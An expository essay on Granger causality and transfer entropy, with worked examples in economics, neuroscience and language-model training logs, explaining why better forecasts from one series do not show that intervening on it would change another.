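# Granger causality and the limits of inferring direction from time series and training runs

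## Time series, forecasts and training logs

Granger causality is a relation between two series of measurements over time. One series Granger-causes a second if its past values improve forecasts of the second beyond what is possible using the second's own past and any other available information. The economist Clive Granger proposed the idea in 1969. Economists and neuroscientists test for it when they have records of two quantities and want to know which drives which, but cannot run an experiment. Machine-learning researchers have recently run the same tests on logs of neural-network training.

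The question behind such tests comes up in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on the training of six language models. The largest has about 379 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Throughout its training, the team logged the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, and the gradient norm, the overall size of the correction that the training procedure computes from that error. The loss mostly falls slowly but occasionally spikes. The team modelled the chance that a spike begins at a given step and found that the gradient norm tended to be high just beforehand. For each standard deviation that the gradient norm was elevated over the preceding ten steps, on a log scale, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in the first phase of training and 1.8 times as high in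 the second. Elevation 11 to 100 steps beforehand did not measurably improve the prediction.

The gradient norm seems to rise just before the loss spikes. An unusually large update could cause the spike by moving the parameters somewhere bad, but the team was not persuaded. They thought the rise came so close to the jump that it "may be part of the spike itself". That possibility seems worth taking seriously, because the team dated each spike from the first step at which the loss was more than five typical fluctuations above its recent median. The loss could already have been rising for a few steps before it crossed that threshold.

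Something else might also move both curves. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on another open language model, found many long, repetitive sequences in the batches of text where spikes occurred. Leaving those sequences out of the loss removed many of the gradient spikes, but not all. *SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) changed the gradients themselves. Setting abnormally large gradient values to zero in a 60-million-parameter model made it better at predicting text. This is good evidence that the large gradients do harm, but it doesn't establish whether they cause the jumps in the loss, which simply coincided with them in the same group's logs.

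Most training logs come without any experiment of this sort, and the analyst has only the numbers and their order.

### Forecasting a series from its own past

A time series is a list of values of one quantity at successive times, usually equally spaced. A lag is a number of steps back along the list. The textbook chapter *Autocorrelations and Autoregressive Models* uses a monthly index of yields on inflation-protected US government bonds, which begins 2.72, 2.50, 2.52, 2.72, 2.40. For month 3, the value at lag 1 is 2.50 and at lag 2 is 2.72.

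An autoregression forecasts a series from its own earlier values. The simplest version uses only the last one:

yₜ = β₀ + β₁yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the value at time t, β₀ and β₁ are constants estimated from the data, and εₜ is the part of yₜ that the past value does not account for. For the bond index, the estimates of β₀ and β₁ are about 0.408 and 0.814. The residual is the actual value minus the fitted forecast.

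| Month | Index | Index one month earlier | Forecast | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.72 | 2.62 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 2.52 | 2.50 | 2.44 | +0.08 |
| 4 | 2.72 | 2.52 | 2.46 | +0.26 |
| 5 | 2.40 | 2.72 | 2.62 | −0.22 |

Over the full 51 months, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.259 for the index. Last month's value alone accounts for about 70% of the variance, so any second series has to improve on a forecast that is already fairly good.

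A residual depends on the fitted model. An innovation is the part of a series that cannot be forecast from the information set, which is everything the forecaster may use at that time. Suppose each value in a series is half the previous value, plus or minus 1 depending on a coin toss. If the previous value is 4 and the coin gives plus 1, the new value is 3 and the innovation is 1. A forecaster who wrongly estimated the coefficient as 0.4 would forecast 1.6 and have a residual of 1.4. The innovation depends on the information set, so it would be zero for a forecaster who knew the result of the toss beforehand.

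The coin tosses, written as a series of plus and minus ones, are an example of white noise: independent draws from one distribution with mean zero. Nothing in their past helps to forecast them. The usual check for this is autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. At lag k it is

rₖ = Σ(yₜ₋ₖ − ȳ)(yₜ − ȳ) / Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean of the series. The bond index has an autocorrelation of 0.814 at lag 1, 0.632 at lag 2 and 0.367 at lag 5. White noise of the same length would give values around zero, with a standard error of 1/√51, or 0.14. The residuals of the fitted autoregression come much closer to that (0.157 at lag 1), although the value at lag 2, −0.289, is about two standard errors out and hints that the one-lag model has missed something.

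These calculations make most sense for a stationary series. Under the standard definition, given in Lancaster University lecture notes, a series is stationary if its mean and variance are the same at all times and the covariance between two values depends only on the lag between them. The series built from half its previous value plus a coin toss is stationary once it has settled down, with a variance of 1/(1 − 0.5²), or about 1.33. A random walk, in which each value is the whole previous value plus a coin toss, is not stationary, because its standard deviation grows. Starting from zero, it has a standard deviation of 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000.

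Training losses are not stationary either, since training is meant to lower them. They can also shift abruptly. In *K2-Horizon*, the largest model's loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of the first phase. The team then changed the mixture of training text and restarted the optimiser, and the loss averaged 1.10 over the next 100 steps. It had fallen to 0.98 by the end of the second phase.

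### Why correlation has no direction

The ordinary correlation between two series x and y is calculated by multiplying each deviation of x from its mean by the deviation of y from its mean at the same time, adding up the products, and dividing by T − 1 times the product of the two standard deviations, where T is the number of observations. Swapping x and y leaves the result unchanged, so even a large correlation based on a lot of data is not evidence for "x drives y" over "y drives x".

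The correlation between two series can depend on which one is lagged. In an invented six-step log, the gradient norm is 1, 1, 4, 1, 1, 1 and the loss is 2, 2, 2, 5, 2, 2. Their same-step correlation is −0.2, whichever series comes first in the formula. The correlation is exactly 1 when each gradient norm is paired with the loss one step later, but −0.25 when each loss is paired with the gradient norm one step later. The online textbook chapter *Stationary Processes* states that, in general, the autocorrelation of a single series is the same at positive and negative lags, while the cross-correlation between two series need not be.

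This is why researchers without an experiment turn to time order. Causes do not come after their effects, so an asymmetry in time looks like a clue to direction. The asymmetry is rarely as clear in real series as it is in the invented log. When two series are strongly autocorrelated, each month's value resembles the previous month's, and a high correlation at one lag tends to spread to neighbouring lags in both directions. An analyst then needs the comparison Granger proposed, which measures how much the past of one series improves a forecast of the other that already uses the other's own past.

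### What happens in a training run

Training starts from parameters with random values and changes them a little at each step so as to lower the loss. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give the basic rule, gradient descent:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

θ stands for all the parameters together and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. With a single parameter at 3 and a loss equal to its square, the slope is 6. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the parameter to 2.4, and the loss drops from 9 to 5.76. The gradient norm is the length of the list of slopes when one treats it as a vector.

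Computing the loss over all the training data at every step would take too much computation, so each step uses a sample of the data called a mini-batch. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon*, this was about 33.6 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The mini-batch gradient equals the gradient over the full data plus noise that averages to zero and is smaller for larger batches. Part of the fluctuation in a logged loss therefore comes from differences in the text sampled for each batch.

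Most large training runs use AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and computes each update from these averages. With the settings in *K2-Horizon*, a gradient still has about 35% of its original weight in the first average ten steps later. Huang and colleagues simulated a single gradient spike under common settings and found that the average of gradients took about 50 steps to recover, while the average of squares had still not recovered after 200. Some of the delay between one training curve and another can therefore come from the optimiser itself.

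AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every parameter towards zero at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay coefficient. For the largest K2 model, that fraction is about 1 in 100,000, so a parameter with no opposing gradient would fall to 36% of its size over 100,000 steps.

The learning rate usually follows a schedule. In the first phase of training the largest K2 model, it rose over 4,500 steps to its peak of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ and then stayed there. The smallest of the six models had a learning rate that declined to a tenth of its peak, and 91% of its loss spikes fell in the first 40% of the run, compared with 43% to 67% for the other five. The team thinks the schedule is the likely reason. If so, the schedule affects when spikes occur, even though it doesn't appear in either the loss curve or the gradient-norm curve.

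The training state at a given step consists of the parameters, the optimiser's averages, and the position in the data and in the schedule. Everything people log is a metric computed during training. In *K2-V2* (2025), on an earlier model, the same team focused on loss spikes, the gradient norm and the parameter norm (the overall size of the parameters), and noted that gradient-norm spikes and loss spikes had a similar distribution over time.

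Another common metric is validation loss, the loss on data kept out of training, which shows whether the model has learned anything that carries over to new examples. The two-curve puzzle also arises with this metric. For example, Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, measured how sharply a small language model's most recent parameter updates concentrated in a few shared directions, and showed that this number tracked the validation loss.

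Developers save a checkpoint, a copy of the model at one step, at regular intervals. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps. When a run goes wrong, developers can return to an earlier checkpoint and continue from there, so a single run may have several branches. In the first phase of the largest K2 model, 184 of the 267 spike episodes were on branches that the team later abandoned, so the record of the path that led to the finished model contains fewer than a third of them.

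The random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting parameters and often the order of the data. Repeating a run with other seeds shows how much of a pattern is due to chance. Researchers routinely do this with small networks, but they normally train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters only once.

### Grokking

Small networks also provide an unusually clear example of one curve rising long before another. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network of about 400,000 parameters on tables of arithmetic, such as division modulo 97, with half of the entries held back for validation. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-back entries barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Grokking is this rise in accuracy on unseen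 data long after the network has fitted its training set.

The delay depends on the set-up. In one of the tasks that Power and colleagues studied, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50% when the training set was already close to the smallest that worked. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the other changes they tried. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced the delay in tasks involving images, language and molecules, and removed it from the arithmetic-like tasks where it had first appeared.

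Grokking is a popular place to look for early signals because the runs take little compute to repeat and many things can change in the gap between memorising the training data and generalising. In *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026), a study of a two-layer network over 15 seeds, training accuracy reached 100% by epoch 25 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and test accuracy passed 50% at a median of epoch 102. One of the logged gradient measures peaked between the two, around epoch 50. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) gives a reason for caution about calling that peak a precursor. In all 179 of its runs that grokked, the network had memorised the training set beforehand, so any quantity that changes during memorisation will change before grokking, whether or not it helps cause it.

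## What it means for one series to Granger-cause another

The idea of judging causes by forecasts came from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who suggested in 1956 that one signal causes another if its past makes the other easier to predict. The memoir *Clive William John Granger* (Hendry and Teräsvirta, 2013) describes how Granger came across this idea. He had been thinking about the cross-spectrum, which breaks down the relationship between two series by frequency and can show how far one lags the other. The cross-spectrum is very hard to interpret when each series affects the other, as economists often suspect, and Granger wanted a testable definition of causality that would cover that case.

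Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, started from an ideal forecaster. Let U be all the information in the universe up to the previous time step, and let U − x be the same information with the history of series x deleted. Write σ²(y | U) for the error variance of the best forecast of y from U. Then x causes y if

σ²(y | U) < σ²(y | U − x)

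A series x Granger-causes a series y if deleting the history of x makes the best possible forecast of y worse. Granger assumed that the future cannot cause the past.

A thought experiment in Granger's *Testing for Causality* (1980, reprinted in 2001) shows how much his definition depends on time order. Suppose x and y are the only two variables in the universe, they are strongly correlated, and God reveals that x does not cause y. One might then accept that y causes x. The direction comes entirely from the extra knowledge, and in Granger's definition time order supplies that knowledge.

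The 1980 paper also widened the definition from the error variance to the whole probability distribution, so that x causes y if deleting x from U changes the probability of any outcome for the next value of y. A series that affects only how widely y varies counts under this definition but not under the 1969 one. Both versions require x to carry information about the future of y that nothing else in U carries. The online lecture notes *Granger causality* call this "unique information".

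### From the universe to a chosen information set

The definition requires U, all the information in the universe, which nobody has. Granger called this the one "completely unreal" part of the definition and replaced U with a chosen set of series, the information set. He also restricted the forecasts to linear ones and the series to stationary ones. He called the result "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D".

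Hendry (2017), in *Granger Causality*, thinks this step produced a different concept, which he calls empirical Granger non-causality. A variable x may seem to cause y only because it is correlated with the real determinant of y, which the analyst left out. Omitted variables or poor measurements can also hide a real link. A link may also hold for only part of the record. Under the gold standard, movements of money determined interest rates in the participating countries, whereas under floating exchange rates, interest rates can affect currency flows. Hendry also points out that the definition ignores the parameters of the process. If a change in the parameters governing x shifts those governing y, an analyst who takes y's parameters as given will miss the connection.

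Hendry says that adding lags of a variable to a model and checking their significance "certainly confuses correlations with causes". That seems to me a fair criticism of the word "causes", but the test still checks whether those lags help with forecasting. Hendry lists ten areas of econometrics where this matters. For example, economists often forecast y on the assumption that x will follow a given path. If y Granger-causes x, that assumption is unsafe, because x will depart from the path as y changes.

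### The restricted and full models

In the linear version, an analyst fits two autoregressions to the same data. The restricted model forecasts y from its own past:

yₜ = α₀ + α₁yₜ₋₁ + … + αₚyₜ₋ₚ + uₜ

The full model adds the past of x:

yₜ = β₀ + β₁yₜ₋₁ + … + βₚyₜ₋ₚ + γ₁xₜ₋₁ + … + γₚxₜ₋ₚ + eₜ

Here p is the lag order, the number of past values of each series in the regression, and uₜ and eₜ are the forecast errors. If the information set contains other series, their past values go into both models. In the linear sense, x does not Granger-cause y if all the γ coefficients are zero. Estimates from real data are never exactly zero, so analysts use a significance test, usually an F-test, to decide whether past values of x reduce the forecast errors by more than chance would.

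The usual measure of the size of the improvement is named after the economist John Geweke, who extended it to groups of series. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, give it as the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances:

G(x→y) = ln( var(uₜ) / var(eₜ) )

G is zero if the past of x does not improve the prediction. It cannot be negative in the data used for fitting, because setting the γ coefficients to zero turns the full model into the restricted one, so the full model fits at least as well. The partial R², which is the share of the restricted model's leftover variance that the full model removes, expresses the same result and equals 1 − e⁻ᴳ.

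The full model can do worse on new data, since some of its coefficients may have fitted noise. Granger's 1980 paper therefore emphasised testing on data not used to fit the models. According to Hendry and Teräsvirta, he was disappointed that most people tested within the sample instead.

### A worked example in both directions

Take two series with mean zero that follow these rules:

xₜ = 0.8xₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

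yₜ = 0.5yₜ₋₁ + 0.5xₜ₋₁ + εₜ

η and ε are independent white noise with variance 1. The past of x enters the equation for y, but the past of y does not enter the equation for x. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, derive formulas for systems of this form, so one can work out the results exactly without simulating any data. The variance of x is 2.78, that of y is 3.49, and their correlation at the same step is 0.59.

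Start with forecasts of y. The full model with one lag recovers the true equation, so its error is ε, with variance 1. The restricted model has only yₜ₋₁, and its best coefficient turns out to be 0.765 rather than 0.5. This is because yₜ₋₁ is correlated with xₜ₋₁ and partly stands in for it. If the last value of y is 1 and the last value of x is 2, the full model forecasts 1.5. If the last x is −2 instead, it forecasts −0.5. The restricted model forecasts 0.765 in both cases. Its error variance is

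1 + 0.5² × 2.78 × (1 − 0.59²) ≈ 1.45

A forecast of x from its own last value has error η, which has variance 1. Adding the past of y does not change that error.

| Direction | Restricted error variance | Full error variance | G | Partial R² | Correlation at lag 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x to y | 1.45 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| y to x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |

The last column shows why a lagged correlation is not enough. The current x has a correlation of 0.48 with the previous y, even though y has no influence on x, because the previous y depends on earlier values of x and x is persistent. Forecasting x from past y alone would cut the error variance from 2.78 to 2.15, and someone might conclude from this that y drives x. But past y does not improve a forecast that already includes the previous value of x.

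G also doesn't measure how strongly y responds to x. In this example, x contributes 0.5² × 2.78, or 0.69, to the variance of the next y. The one-lag comparison attributes only 0.45 of this to x, because yₜ₋₁ already accounts for the rest. Cattafesta and colleagues show that the missing share, 35% here, is the squared correlation between the two series. So G shrinks as x and y become more strongly correlated, even if the coefficients and the variance of x stay the same.

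In the restricted model, which leaves out x, older values of y help to predict y because they carry information about what x was doing. In this example, including them only reduces the error variance from 1.449 to 1.448. But if the coefficient of y on its own last value were 0 instead of 0.5, a restricted model with one lag would have an error variance of 1.51 and G would be 0.41, whereas a restricted model with the whole history of y would still give 0.37. The difference comes from leaving out the older values of y, but an analyst could easily credit it to x. Renault and Scidá (2016), in *Causality and Markovianity*, argue that people have overestimated the amount of causality by mixing the loss from omitting x with the loss from omitting older values of y.

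### Feedback and links within one time step

Nothing in the definition forces a choice between "x drives y" and "y drives x". Granger called it feedback when each series improves forecasts of the other, and gave this example:

xₜ = b yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

yₜ = c xₜ₋₂ + ηₜ

With b = 1, c = 0.5 and noise of variance 1, G is ln 2 (about 0.69) from y to x and ln 1.25 (about 0.22) from x to y. Granger also defined the causality lag, the number of steps back to the most recent value that helps prediction. It is one step from y to x and two from x to y. Each series depends on the other, so the larger G from y to x doesn't make y "the driver".

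The present value of x may also help to predict the present value of y, even given the past values of every series in the information set. Granger called this instantaneous causality. In a linear model, it is a correlation between the innovations of the two series, so it has no direction. A model in which x affects y within the same time step fits as well as one in which y affects x.

Granger thought instantaneous causality was often only apparent, and offered two explanations. The data may be recorded too infrequently, as when x affects y after a day but the records are weekly. Or the analysis may omit a variable that affects both series. For example, the loss and gradient norm at one training step come from the same mini-batch, so an unusually difficult batch could raise both without either raising the other.

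### Looking forwards from y

The economist Christopher Sims proved that another test is equivalent to the linear version of Granger's. If x affects later values of y, those values should contain information about x. In Sims's test, x does not cause y if future values of y do not improve the best linear estimate of the current x from present and past values of y.

Chamberlain (1981), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, asked whether Granger's and Sims's conditions are still equivalent without the restriction to linear forecasts. Linear forecasts are a poor fit for yes-or-no variables, such as whether someone has a job. In Chamberlain's version, x does not Granger-cause y if, given the past of y, the next y is statistically independent of the whole past of x. This condition implies the corresponding version of Sims's condition, but the reverse does not hold.

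For a counterexample, let each x be an independent coin toss, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let each y be the product of the two preceding values of x. The last two values of x together determine the next y exactly. But any single value of x is independent of the entire series y, because the other value in each product is equally likely to keep or flip its sign. Sims's condition therefore holds, which wrongly suggests that x does not cause y. Chamberlain restored the equivalence by adding the past of x to the information taken as known in Sims's condition, provided that the influence of the distant past fades.

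The linear test misses the link in this example because y is uncorrelated with every earlier x. It can also report a link from x to y when x adds nothing to a correct forecast. Chamberlain warns that if y depends nonlinearly on its own past, a linear model leaves some predictable error, which the past of x may help to correct.

### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy is a measure that does not assume linear relationships. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), defined it using entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to encode the outcome of a random variable. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The transfer entropy from x to y is

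T(x→y) = H(yₜ | past of y) − H(yₜ | past of y and past of x)

where H(A | B) is the entropy that remains in A for someone who has B. In the coin-toss example, the past of y leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the next y, and the last two values of x remove it. The transfer entropy is therefore 1 bit, whereas G is 0.

For Gaussian variables, meaning those whose joint distribution is normal, the two measures amount to the same thing. The entropy of a Gaussian variable with variance σ² is ½ ln σ² plus a constant, so the difference between two entropies is half the logarithm of the ratio of the variances. Barnett and colleagues proved the general result:

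G(x→y) = 2T(x→y)

with T in natural-logarithm units. In the worked example, a G of 0.37 corresponds to a transfer entropy of about 0.19, or 0.27 bits. Using transfer entropy to look for nonlinear effects is therefore pointless if the data really are Gaussian. If they aren't, a nonzero G still implies a nonzero transfer entropy, but the coin tosses show that the reverse can fail. The extra generality has a price, as transfer entropy is harder to estimate from limited data and its significance is harder to test.

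Schreiber tried transfer entropy on the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping person with apnoea. Delayed mutual information, roughly a nonlinear counterpart of lagged correlation, was almost the same in both directions, but transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath over a considerable range of measurement scales. This fitted the patient's breathing pattern, which came in bursts that seemed to start when the heart rate crossed a threshold. Schreiber nonetheless noted that both signals could be responding to a common external trigger.

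### How adding a variable changes the answer

A pairwise test uses only x and y, while a conditional test also includes the past of other series in both models. The two can give different results when there is a common driver, a third quantity that affects both x and y. Suppose z is white noise, x equals z one step earlier plus noise, and y equals z two steps earlier plus noise, where z and both noise terms have variance 1. Forecasts of y from its own past have an error variance of 2. Adding the past of x reduces it to 1.5, so G is 0.29 and x Granger-causes y. If both models also include the past of z, each has an error variance of 1, so x no longer Granger-causes y.

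*Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) compared pairwise transfer entropy with a conditional version on networks whose links were known. Both recovered the true links on simple loops, but the pairwise measure found many false links on branching trees, where different branches share an ancestor.

Conditioning also removes links that run through an intermediate variable. Suppose x affects z one step later, and z affects y one step after that. Then x Granger-causes y in a pairwise test but not in a test that includes z. *Information Flows?* (2015) describes separating direct from indirect dependence in this way as the main advantage of conditional transfer entropy. But x still improves a forecast of y two steps ahead, because the latest x has not yet reached z. If all the noise variances are 1, including x reduces the error variance of that forecast from 3 to 2. Renault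 and Dufour (1998) showed in *Short Run and Long Run Causality in Time Series* that non-causality one step ahead and non-causality at every horizon are different conditions once the information set contains additional variables.

A link can also disappear because another series contains the same information. Granger discussed a case in which x and z are both noisy measurements of a hidden series, and y depends on that hidden series one step earlier. He wrote that neither x nor z causes y when both are in the information set. I think this is a slip. If the hidden series is white noise and all the variances are 1, the forecast error variance for y is 1.5 with one measurement and 1.33 with both, so each measurement still improves the forecast. Granger's conclusion does hold if z is an exact copy of x, because removing either one then doesn't make the forecast worse.

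Series that carry partly the same information weaken each other's measured links. Cattafesta and colleagues studied this in resting-brain scans of 10 people, with 80 regions per person. They compared a one-lag Granger measure with the response that the fitted model implied for typical fluctuations in the source region. The Granger measure was 39.4% lower than this response when the test conditioned only on the receiving region, and 73.0% lower when it also conditioned on all the other regions.

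Adding a variable can also create a link. Suppose y equals a hidden series w one step earlier plus noise, and an instrument measures w but picks up interference x, so it reads z = w + x. The variances of w, x and the noise are again 1, and x is independent of both w and y. In a pairwise test, x does not improve forecasts of y, and the error variance stays at 2. Adding z to the forecast reduces it to 1.5. Adding x as well reduces it to 1, because subtracting x from z recovers w exactly. Relative to an information set that includes z, x Granger-causes y with a G of 0.41, although y would be exactly the same without the interference.

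## Why a better forecast is not the effect of an intervention

The interference in the last example helps forecast y without affecting it. Forecasting y after seeing x and predicting y after someone changes x are different problems, and their answers can differ even with unlimited data.

### Seeing a value and setting it

A conditional forecast uses P(yₜ₊₁ | xₜ = 2), the distribution of the next y when x happens to be 2. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator represents an intervention. P(yₜ₊₁ | do(xₜ = 2)) is the distribution of the next y when someone sets x to 2 from outside, whatever it would otherwise have been, and the rest of the system responds as it normally would.

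Pearl and Mackenzie's *The Book of Why* explains the difference in terms of wiggling. An arrow from A to C in a causal diagram means that wiggling A alone would change the probability of C. If B affects both A and C, and neither A nor C affects the other, then A and C move together, but wiggling A does nothing to C.

*Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* (2023) uses the do-operator to define a direct effect between time series. A series x has a direct effect on y if setting the past of x to different values, while holding the past of everything else fixed, changes the distribution of y. Granger's definition also isolates the history of x from all other information, but it uses only histories that occurred without intervention.

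Eichler and Didelez (2012), in *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models*, allow for several kinds of intervention on x, such as fixing it at a value, making it follow a rule based on past observations, or drawing it at random from a known distribution. They measure the effect by the average of y some number of steps later. For series with mean zero, this equals the difference between the average of y with the intervention and the average with x left alone.

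### What the step from forecast to effect assumes

To get from "x Granger-causes y" to "changing x would change y", an analyst needs several premises besides the test result:

1. There is no omitted common driver. The information set includes anything that affects y and would otherwise make the past of x informative about it.
2. The sampling is frequent enough to preserve the order of events.
3. The model is correct, so that the past of x is not just making up for errors in how the model uses the past of y.
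4. The mechanism is stable. When someone sets x, y responds as it did when x took that value by itself.

Hendry illustrates the last premise with a car. Braking normally stops it, but not if someone has cut the brake cable. The same problem can be less obvious in economic policy. Suppose y responds to the previous value of a policy instrument with a coefficient of 0.5, but the baseline of y falls by 0.3 whenever the authorities raise the instrument's baseline by 1. Raising the instrument's baseline by 1 then increases y by 0.2 rather than 0.5. Economists call an instrument super exogenous if, among other things, such changes to its baseline don't alter its relationship with y. Hendry argues that policy analysis needs this property.

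Eichler and Didelez also require that the intervention carry no information about earlier values or about the other series at the same moment, and that it affect the future only through the new value of x. A central bank that raises interest rates and publishes a gloomy forecast at the same time may violate the last condition, because the forecast could also affect spending.

The opposite inference, from "x does not Granger-cause y" to "changing x would not change y", needs similar premises and also requires that x vary in ways the rest of the information set does not determine.

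### A link without an effect

Let z be daily rainfall in some hills, relative to its average, and treat it as white noise with variance 1. The rain reaches a gauge on a short stream after one day, and a gauge on a separate, longer stream after two:

xₜ = zₜ₋₁ + εₜ

yₜ = zₜ₋₂ + ηₜ

The local disturbances ε and η are independent white noise with variance 0.25. The analyst has the two gauge readings but no record of the rain.

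Each value of y reflects a different day's rain, so the past of y is no help and the restricted model has an error variance of 1.25. Yesterday's x, however, contains the same rain as today's y. Their covariance is 1 and the variance of x is 1.25, so the best forecast of yₜ is 0.8xₜ₋₁. Its error is 0.2zₜ₋₂ − 0.8εₜ₋₁ + ηₜ, with variance

0.04 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.45

G from x to y is therefore ln(1.25/0.45), or 1.02, and the partial R² is 0.64. G from y to x is zero, because today's x contains rain that has not yet reached any earlier reading. This is a strong one-way link, with a G nearly three times the 0.37 in the earlier worked example, where x did affect y.

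Suppose someone pumps water into the short stream until its gauge reads 2. After a natural reading of 2, the forecast for the long stream is 1.6, but after the pumping the correct forecast is 0, because the rain in the hills has not changed. An engineer who relied on the regression to control flooding on the long stream would dam the short one, which would not reduce the flooding.

More data would only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise. Recording z would remove the link, as in the earlier common-driver example. Without z, nothing in the two series gives the problem away. Consider a different system in which x is white noise with variance 1.25 and

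yₜ = 0.8xₜ₋₁ + wₜ

where w is independent white noise with variance 0.45. If all the noise is Gaussian, x and y have exactly the same joint distribution as the two gauge readings. In this system, though, setting x to 2 really does raise the expected next y to 1.6. Telling the two systems apart requires outside knowledge, a record of z or an intervention, which for a training run can mean continuing from a checkpoint with something changed.

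### An effect without a link

A good thermostat produces the opposite error. Let y be a room's temperature relative to its target, and u the heater's output relative to its normal setting:

yₜ = 0.9yₜ₋₁ + 0.5uₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here e is white noise with variance 1, which represents the effect of draughts and open doors. If the heater stays at its normal setting, the temperature has a variance of 1/(1 − 0.9²), or 5.26. If the thermostat instead sets uₜ = −1.8yₜ, the coefficient on yₜ₋₁ becomes 0.9 − 0.5 × 1.8 = 0, so yₜ = eₜ and the variance falls to 1.

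The temperature is now white noise, and no past value of anything in the record helps to forecast it. G from u to y is zero. The regression with both series does not even have a unique solution, because u is an exact multiple of y. Coefficients of 0.9 and 0.5 fit no better than 0 and 0. Yet overriding the thermostat and turning the heater up by 1 for one step would raise the next temperature by 0.5. The heater's effect is invisible because the thermostat uses it so well. (An optimiser is also part of a feedback loop, since it computes each update from the current gradient.)

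A slightly faulty thermostat would be more informative. Let uₜ = −1.8yₜ + jₜ, where the jitter j is white noise independent of everything else. Then

yₜ = 0.5jₜ₋₁ + eₜ

With jitter of variance 1, forecasts from the past of y alone have an error variance of 1.25. An analyst who also has u can recover the jitter by adding 1.8yₜ₋₁ to uₜ₋₁. The full model now has a unique solution with the true coefficients, 0.9 and 0.5, and an error variance of 1, because the fault adds random variation to u, as a small randomised experiment would.

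| Standard deviation of jitter | Variance of temperature | G from u to y | Effect of one unit of u | Steps for an estimate two standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | No number is enough |
| 0.1 | 1.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.5 | About 1,600 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.22 | 0.5 | About 16 |

The heater is equally powerful in all three rows, so G here depends on how erratic the thermostat is. The jitter also makes the room's temperature less steady.

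Changing the rule also changes the forecasting relationship. If someone resets the thermostat to uₜ = −yₜ, the temperature follows yₜ = 0.4yₜ₋₁ + eₜ. The best forecast used to be zero and is now 0.4 times the last value, although the room and the heater have not changed. *Granger-Causality and Stabilization Policy* (Buiter, 1984) made this criticism of using Granger tests to judge economic policy. The tests measure "incremental predictive content" under the existing rule and do not show whether the economy would behave the same way under another.

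### When people act on expectations

A thermostat reacts to the current temperature, but people also react to what they expect. *Why U.S. Money does not Cause U.S. Output* (Rodríguez and Rowe, 2005) argues that this is why economists have struggled to find an effect of money on US output in the data. Suppose the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, always sets the money supply so that expected output equals its trend. Output then departs from trend only by the Fed's forecast errors, which are uncorrelated with anything the Fed knew at the time, including the money supply.

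A small model shows how this works. Let the Fed see a shock s, with variance 1, one period before it affects output:

yₜ₊₁ = sₜ + 0.5mₜ + eₜ₊₁

The Fed sets the money supply to mₜ = −2sₜ, which cancels the shock and leaves yₜ₊₁ = eₜ₊₁. An analyst who cannot observe s sees money vary widely, with a variance of 4, but sees no response in output. Unlike the thermostat's regression, this one has a unique solution, and the coefficient on money is zero.

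A second economy has the same monetary policy but is not hit by the shock, so its output is 0.5mₜ plus noise of variance 1. Adding past money to the forecast reduces the error variance from 2 to 1, and G is 0.69. Rodríguez and Rowe saw Hong Kong as roughly this case. Hong Kong pegs its currency to the US dollar and so largely imports US monetary policy, which the Fed sets without regard to Hong Kong's output. Rodríguez and Rowe ran Granger tests on quarterly data from 1986 to 1999. The table gives their p-values, each of which is the probability of getting a test statistic at least as large as the one observed if there were no link.

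| US policy variable | Output | Seven lags of the policy variable | The same lags plus long-run terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money supply | US | 0.69, 0.65 | 0.77, 0.60 |
| Money supply | Hong Kong | 0.07, 0.06 | 0.02, 0.00 |
| Interest rate | US | 0.91, 0.83 | 0.94, 0.66 |
| Interest rate | Hong Kong | 0.14, 0.15 | 0.09, 0.01 |

The two numbers in each cell come from models without and with a time trend in the long-run relationship between the series. The two economies differ in the predicted direction throughout. In a separate breakdown of errors in three-year-ahead forecasts, US money accounted for 26% of the error variance for Hong Kong's output and 4% for US output.

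Still, this evidence is fairly weak. None of the Hong Kong tests on the policy variable's lags alone reaches the usual 0.05 threshold. The long-run terms combine the policy variable with both countries' output, so a significant result there need not come from the policy variable. The models also estimate at least 26 coefficients from about 48 usable quarters, and Rodríguez and Rowe advise caution because of the sample size. When they left US output out of the Hong Kong model, one version of the interest-rate test gave a p-value of 0.68. Some of the shocks the Fed was responding to may also have hit Hong Kong directly, which would make US policy and Hong Kong's output look linked even if the policy had no effect there.

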